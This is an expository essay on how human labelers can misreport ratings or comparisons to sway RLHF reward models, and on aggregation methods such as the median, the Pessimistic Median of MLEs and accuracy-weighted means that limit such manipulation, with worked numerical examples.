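Suppose two answers, X and Y, have the same values on every feature the reward model uses, so they always get the same score. Anna rates X, which she thinks deserves an 8. Ben and Carl rate Y, and give it a 3 and a 5. If Anna reports 8, training on absolute error gives both answers the median of the three ratings, 5. If she cares only about the score of X, she can't do better by reporting a different number.

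But suppose she also thinks Y is a bad answer that deserves a 2, and cares more about Y because users will often get answers like it. She can lower the shared score to 3 by reporting 2 for X, but then her rating of X reflects her opinion of Y. Real reward models can tell most answers apart, so rating one answer usually has less effect on other answers' scores. Still, any reward model that generalises from one answer to another gives raters some incentive to misreport in this way.

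### When each answer has few ratings

Developers often need judgements on a very large number of answers, and may collect only one for each. The median and the mean are then both equal to that single rating. A labeler who wants the score to match his opinion still has no reason to lie, but if he is careless or malicious, there are no other ratings to limit his effect on the score.

Fixed ballots can limit the effect of a lone rating. If the developers add ballots at 4 and 6 to the ratings of every answer, a single rating of 10 produces a score of 6. If three labelers give 9, 9 and 10, the full list is 4, 6, 9, 9 and 10, and the score is 9. The ballots matter less as ratings accumulate, and because the developers choose them in advance, labelers with single-peaked preferences still can't gain by rating dishonestly. However, an excellent answer with only one rating can't score above 6.

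Sparse ratings also make it harder to compare answers, because different people may have rated them. Suppose a generous labeler would give answer X a 10 and answer Y an 8, while a strict labeler would give X a 3 and Y a 1. Both think X is better, but if only the strict labeler rates X and only the generous one rates Y, X scores 3 and Y scores 8.

An obvious correction is to subtract each labeler's average rating from all his ratings, but this creates a new incentive to misreport. Suppose a labeler honestly rates X and two other answers 7 each. His average is 7, so his corrected rating of X is 0. If he rates the other two 1 instead, his average falls to 3 and his corrected rating of X rises to 4. Taking the median of the corrected ratings limits how far he can move X's score, but he still has a reason to underrate the other two, even if he doesn't care how they score.

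Comparisons avoid the problem of different scales, since both the generous and the strict labeler would choose X over Y. But comparisons don't protect against labelers who misreport to change the policy.

### How one labeler can change the policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues study labelers who care only about the final policy. The developers describe each answer by a list of numbers called *features*, which might measure its length or how formal it is. Each labeler has a weight for every feature, and his reward for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by his weight for it. The developers want the policy with the highest average reward across labelers, which the researchers call *social welfare*. The developers don't see the weights, so they estimate them from each labeler's comparisons. A labeler can lie by making the choices that someone with different weights would make.

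The simplest example has two labelers and two possible answers, with features (1/2, 1/2) for *a* and (3/4, 0) for *b*. The first labeler cares only about the first feature, so his weights are (1, 0). The second cares only about the other feature, so his are (0, 1). The first labeler lies by acting as if his weights were (1, −1):

| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
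| Second labeler's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeler's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first labeler lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both labelers are honest, the developers choose *a*. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, this counts against *a*, and the developers choose *b* instead. That raises his reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second labeler's from 0.5 to 0.

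Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the labeler would choose *b* over *a* in 56 per cent of comparisons if he answered according to his true weights, and in 68 per cent if he answered according to the false ones. The developers couldn't easily detect the lie from his answers, because another labeler might really have those weights.

The same lie can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler instead of the average. Suppose the second labeler's weights are (1/2, 1/2). He gets 0.5 from *a* and 0.375 from *b*, so if both labelers are honest, the worst-off labeler does better under *a*. If the first labeler pretends that *a* is worth nothing to him, the method switches to *b*.

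A single labeler can also harm the others far more than he gains. In an example based on a construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, ten labelers have weights (1, 0, 0) and an eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Answer *a* has features (0.99, 0, 0), and answer *b* has (0, 0.1, 0.995). With honest reports, *a* has a total reward of 9.9 and *b* has 0.1. If the eleventh labeler reports (0, 0, 10), the reported total for *b* rises to 9.95 and the developers choose it. He gains 0.1, while each of the other ten loses 0.99.

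Nobody, including him, cares about the third feature, which might be whether an answer ends with a particular phrase. A coordinate-wise median of the eleven sets of weights would stop this attack because ten of the eleven weights on the third feature are 0.

### Why no strategyproof method always does well

These methods can be manipulated, so developers might want a strategyproof one. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit.

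The proof treats the RLHF problem as an election. One question has several possible answers, each with its own feature, so a labeler's weights can put the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule, if it is deterministic, either lets one labeler dictate the result or only ever chooses between two answers. Either kind of rule can produce very low social welfare.

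Suppose one of five labelers is the dictator. Answer *a* is worth 1 to him and nothing to the other four, while answer *b* is worth 0.99 to him and 1 to each of them. The method chooses *a* because he prefers it, which gives an average reward of 0.2, although *b* would give 0.998. A method that can choose only between two fixed answers can't choose a third, even if everyone agrees that the third is excellent and the other two are nearly worthless.

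Randomisation doesn't avoid the problem. By Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance, a strategyproof random method must be a mixture of dictators and choices between two fixed answers. Suppose each of *k* labelers has a different favourite, which he values at 1, and they all value the same compromise at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. A dictator never chooses the compromise because it is nobody's favourite. Two fixed answers will rarely include it, because it could be any of a large number of answers. The average reward is therefore close to 1/*k*, while the compromise would have given 0.99.

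If rewards are never negative, developers can reach the bound by choosing a labeler at random and adopting his favourite answer. Each labeler has a 1/*k* chance of getting his favourite, which is worth at least as much to him as the answer that is best for the group. So no strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share than this lottery.

The result describes the worst case, and welfare will be much higher when labelers mostly agree. If they all have the same favourite, even a rule that follows a single labeler chooses the best answer. But developers who want a guarantee that holds however labelers disagree have to give up either strategyproofness or most of the social welfare.

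### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

On a single scale, the median escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because raters have single-peaked preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also restrict the problem, but by making an assumption about which policies are possible. Their method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, works like this:

1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that make his comparisons most probable. This is his maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
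2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that is very likely to contain the weights the labeler is reporting. The more comparisons he makes, the smaller this region gets.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take their coordinate-wise median. Repeating this for every possible choice produces a whole set of medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest average reward it would get under any of these medians.
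5. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The last two steps are the pessimistic part, and they prevent the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. If the developers knew all the weights exactly, each region would be a single point, and the method would choose the best policy for the median weights.

The method combines the labelers' estimated weights rather than their judgements of each answer, so it doesn't need several people to compare the same pair. Unlike ordinary training on pooled comparisons, it needs a record of who made each comparison and enough comparisons from each person to estimate that person's weights.

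### Why the features have to fill a box

A policy can be described by the average features of the answers it produces. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that these averages fill a box, so the developers can set each one anywhere in its range, regardless of the others. Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and both averages can be anything from −1 to 1. If the median weights are 0.5 for length and −1 for formality, the best policy makes answers as long and as informal as possible. The best policy would be the same if the weights were 100 and −0.01, because only their signs matter.

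With an odd number of labelers, the sign of the median weight is the sign that most labelers have, if no weight is exactly zero. (With an even number, the developers must again avoid averaging the two middle weights.) The method is then a majority vote on each feature, with two options, more or less of it. Take three labelers:

| | Weight on length | Weight on formality |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 3 | −1 |
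| Second labeler | −1 | −2 |
| Third labeler | 0.5 | 4 |
| Median | 0.5 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Under the mean, the policy gives long, formal answers. The second labeler can make them informal by reporting −4 instead of −2 for formality, which makes the mean weight negative. Under the median, the policy gives long, informal answers. The third labeler wants formal answers much more than the others want informal ones, but no report of his can change the sign of the median. A labeler who agrees with the median's sign on a feature already has what he wants on that feature. Since the features don't constrain each other, nobody can gain by giving up one to get another.

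The method can also reduce total reward. In the example, the majority vote does not account for how strongly the third labeler feels, so it selects the long and informal policy, which gives the three labelers a total reward of 1.5, over the long and formal one, which would give them 3.5.

Without the box, labelers can manipulate the median even if the developers know everyone's reported weights exactly. For example, the only two options might be the earlier answers *a* and *b*, with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0). One labeler has weights of (1, 0.4), and the other two report (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9).

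| First labeler's report | Median weights | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | His true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4), honest | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.7 from *a* |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.75 from *b* |

The labeler likes both features, but *b* has more of the one he prefers. Reporting his true weight on the other feature would help *a*, so he hides it. If the possible answers formed a box, with every combination of feature levels available, he could get a lot of both features and would have no reason to hide his weight. With only two answers, the developers could let labelers vote directly between them, which is strategyproof, but that doesn't work with three or more answers.

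The box assumption is hard for a language model to satisfy because developers can't set the features of an answer independently. An answer that cites more sources is usually longer, and a very short answer can't also be thorough. The theory also assumes that the developers know all the relevant features and that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds of reward and more limited sets of policies to future work. For now, their theorem is better evidence that a median can work in principle than that it would work in a commercial chatbot.

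### How strong the guarantee is

Even in a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developers have to estimate the weights. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the most that labeler *i* can gain by misreporting is

constant × *κᵢ* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of labelers and *n* the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The number *κᵢ* measures how badly labeler *i*'s comparisons cover the features that a policy might produce. For example, if he never compares a formal answer with an informal one, his data contain little information about his weight on formality, and *κᵢ* is large. He can't influence *κᵢ*, because the developers choose the pairs.

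If a labeler makes four times as many comparisons of the same kind, the bound falls by about half. But its constant can be large, because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the maximum size of the rewards. This factor is about 5 if rewards can range from -1 to 1, and about 150 if they can range from -5 to 5. A labeler with very strong preferences almost always makes the same choice, so his comparisons show which answer he prefers but not by how much.

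Labelers still have some incentive to exaggerate because an estimate can have the wrong sign. A labeler who slightly prefers formal answers, with a weight of 0.05, might happen to choose informal ones more often in a small sample. He makes this mistake much less likely if he acts as though his weight were 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a labeler following a dominant strategy may exaggerate his weights like this but never reverses their signs. Such exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee for social welfare, so the guarantee doesn't require labelers to be perfectly honest.

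That guarantee limits how far social welfare can fall below its maximum. The bound has two parts, leaving out constants:

√(*d* log(*k*/*δ*)/*k*) + *k* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*) × coverage

"Coverage" here depends only on the best policy, whereas *κᵢ* depends on every policy that a lie might produce. The second part comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers. If the number of labelers doubles, each one has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing. The total number of comparisons then rises about eightfold, which would be expensive with paid labelers.

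The first part comes from using the median weights when social welfare depends on the mean. It shrinks as the number of labelers grows only if the median approaches the mean, as it does when labelers' weights are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers have a weight of 0.1 on some feature and 40 per cent have a weight of −1. The mean is −0.34, but the median is 0.1 however many labelers there are, so the method pushes the feature in the wrong direction. For the policy to approach the best one in a box, the mean and the median need to have the same sign for each feature. This condition can fail when a mild majority faces a strongly opposed minority, which is not rare in disputes about what a chatbot should do.

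### Labelers who want influence over time

Labelers in Hao and Duan's model have a different aim. Each wants the system to give their reports as much total weight as possible over many rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, *N* labelers see pairs of answers and report a probability that the first answer in each pair is better. The system combines these reports, uses the result to train the policy, and can then change each labeler's weight for the next round.

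One model of median aggregation gives all the weight to the labeler whose report is the median and none to the others, so each labeler wants his report to be the median. Suppose the honest probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The labeler at 0.7 gets no weight if he is honest, but by reporting 0.5 he ties for the median and may be chosen. In equilibrium, all the labelers report the same number, since anyone who reports a different one gets no weight. That number can be anything from 0 to 1 and need not be anyone's opinion.

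The median already had equilibria in which everyone reports the same number, but raters with single-peaked preferences never did worse by reporting honestly than by joining in. Here, a labeler who reports honestly instead of joining in loses his weight. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, because these labelers care about whose report the system uses, not about the number in it.

Weight is an odd measure of influence, though. When the labeler at 0.7 switches to 0.5, the result stays at 0.5, so he hasn't moved it towards his opinion. Hao and Duan start from labelers who want to pull the result towards their own preferences, but in their model labelers gain from matching the median even when this doesn't change the result. The model fits a labeler who wants a good record with his employer better than one who wants to change the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their model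 with this one on similar grounds, and argue that people care about what the final policy does.

To encourage honesty, Hao and Duan replace the median with a weighted mean that depends on accuracy. All labelers start with a weight of 1. After each round, the system learns which answer in each pair was really better and updates every labeler's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − *α* × his average squared error)

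A correct answer counts as 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if the second was, and *α* controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose a labeler believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the first answer is better. If he reports *r*, his expected squared error is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is smallest when *r* is 0.7, so he does best by reporting what he believes. If he exaggerates to 1, his expected error rises from 0.21 to 0.30 and he can expect to lose more weight.

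The measure of success is *regret*, the system's total squared error minus that of the labeler who was most accurate in hindsight. Under both the mean and the median, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen, for example, when one labeler is right every time but the others keep the combined report far from the truth. With accuracy-based weights, the regret after *T* rounds is at most 3√(*T* ln(*N*)/2). For five labelers, that is at most 0.27 per round over 100 rounds and 0.027 per round over 10,000.

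Another simulation was based on summaries of Reddit posts, with the labelers' preferences and the correct answers both generated at random. With five labelers over 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect how accurate each labeler was. With 100 labelers, average regret fell towards zero under the new method but not under the mean or the median. The weights behaved as the theory predicts, but since no people took part, the simulation didn't test whether the weights would lead real labelers to be honest.

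The method also assumes that the system eventually learns the correct answer to each comparison, which Hao and Duan suggest it could get from customers' experience. This may work when the question is whether a program runs or which summary customers find more useful. It is much harder when the question is whether a chatbot should be blunt or tactful, because customers disagree about that for the same reasons labelers do.

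If the "correct" answer is whatever a customer prefers, the method rewards labelers for predicting customers' preferences. A labeler who strongly prefers the blunt answer but expects only 30 per cent of customers to agree does best by reporting 0.3. The proof avoids this conflict by assuming that each labeler believes his own preference equals the probability of being right, which isn't true of people who know they are in a minority.

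### Labelers without a settled opinion

All these methods assume that a labeler has a preference to report, truthfully or not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often false. They point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having a real opinion, made up preferences on the spot from the context, or understood the same question in different ways. They consider these problems common in the value judgements that matter most for RLHF, and argue that researchers should check whether the judgements measure anything before deciding how to combine them.

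The proof that the median is strategyproof assumes that each rater has an ideal score. If a labeler would give an answer a 4 after reading a good one and a 7 after reading a bad one, he may not have a fixed ideal for the median to protect. The usual statistical model treats such differences as random noise around stable rewards. If the noise is independent from one comparison to the next, more comparisons will average it out. But if everyone reads the good answer first, the ratings may all fall together, and the median will fall with them because it only limits the effect of a few odd ratings.

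Labelers may also put in little effort. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labelers as choosing both how much effort to put in and whether to tell the truth, and warn that either low effort or dishonesty can seriously damage the training data. A contractor paid per comparison may care more about finishing quickly than about changing the policy. The median gives him no reason to read the answers, and if the other labelers are evenly split on some feature, his careless choices decide the result.

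Some of these problems have simpler remedies than a new voting rule. Suppose 20 per cent of labelers always choose whichever answer appears first, and 45 per cent of the rest prefer A to B. If A always appears first, it gets 56 per cent of the votes and wins under both the median and the mean. If the developers show the two answers in random order, A gets about 46 per cent and B wins. The developers could also show some labelers the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to see how many choose the same answer both times.
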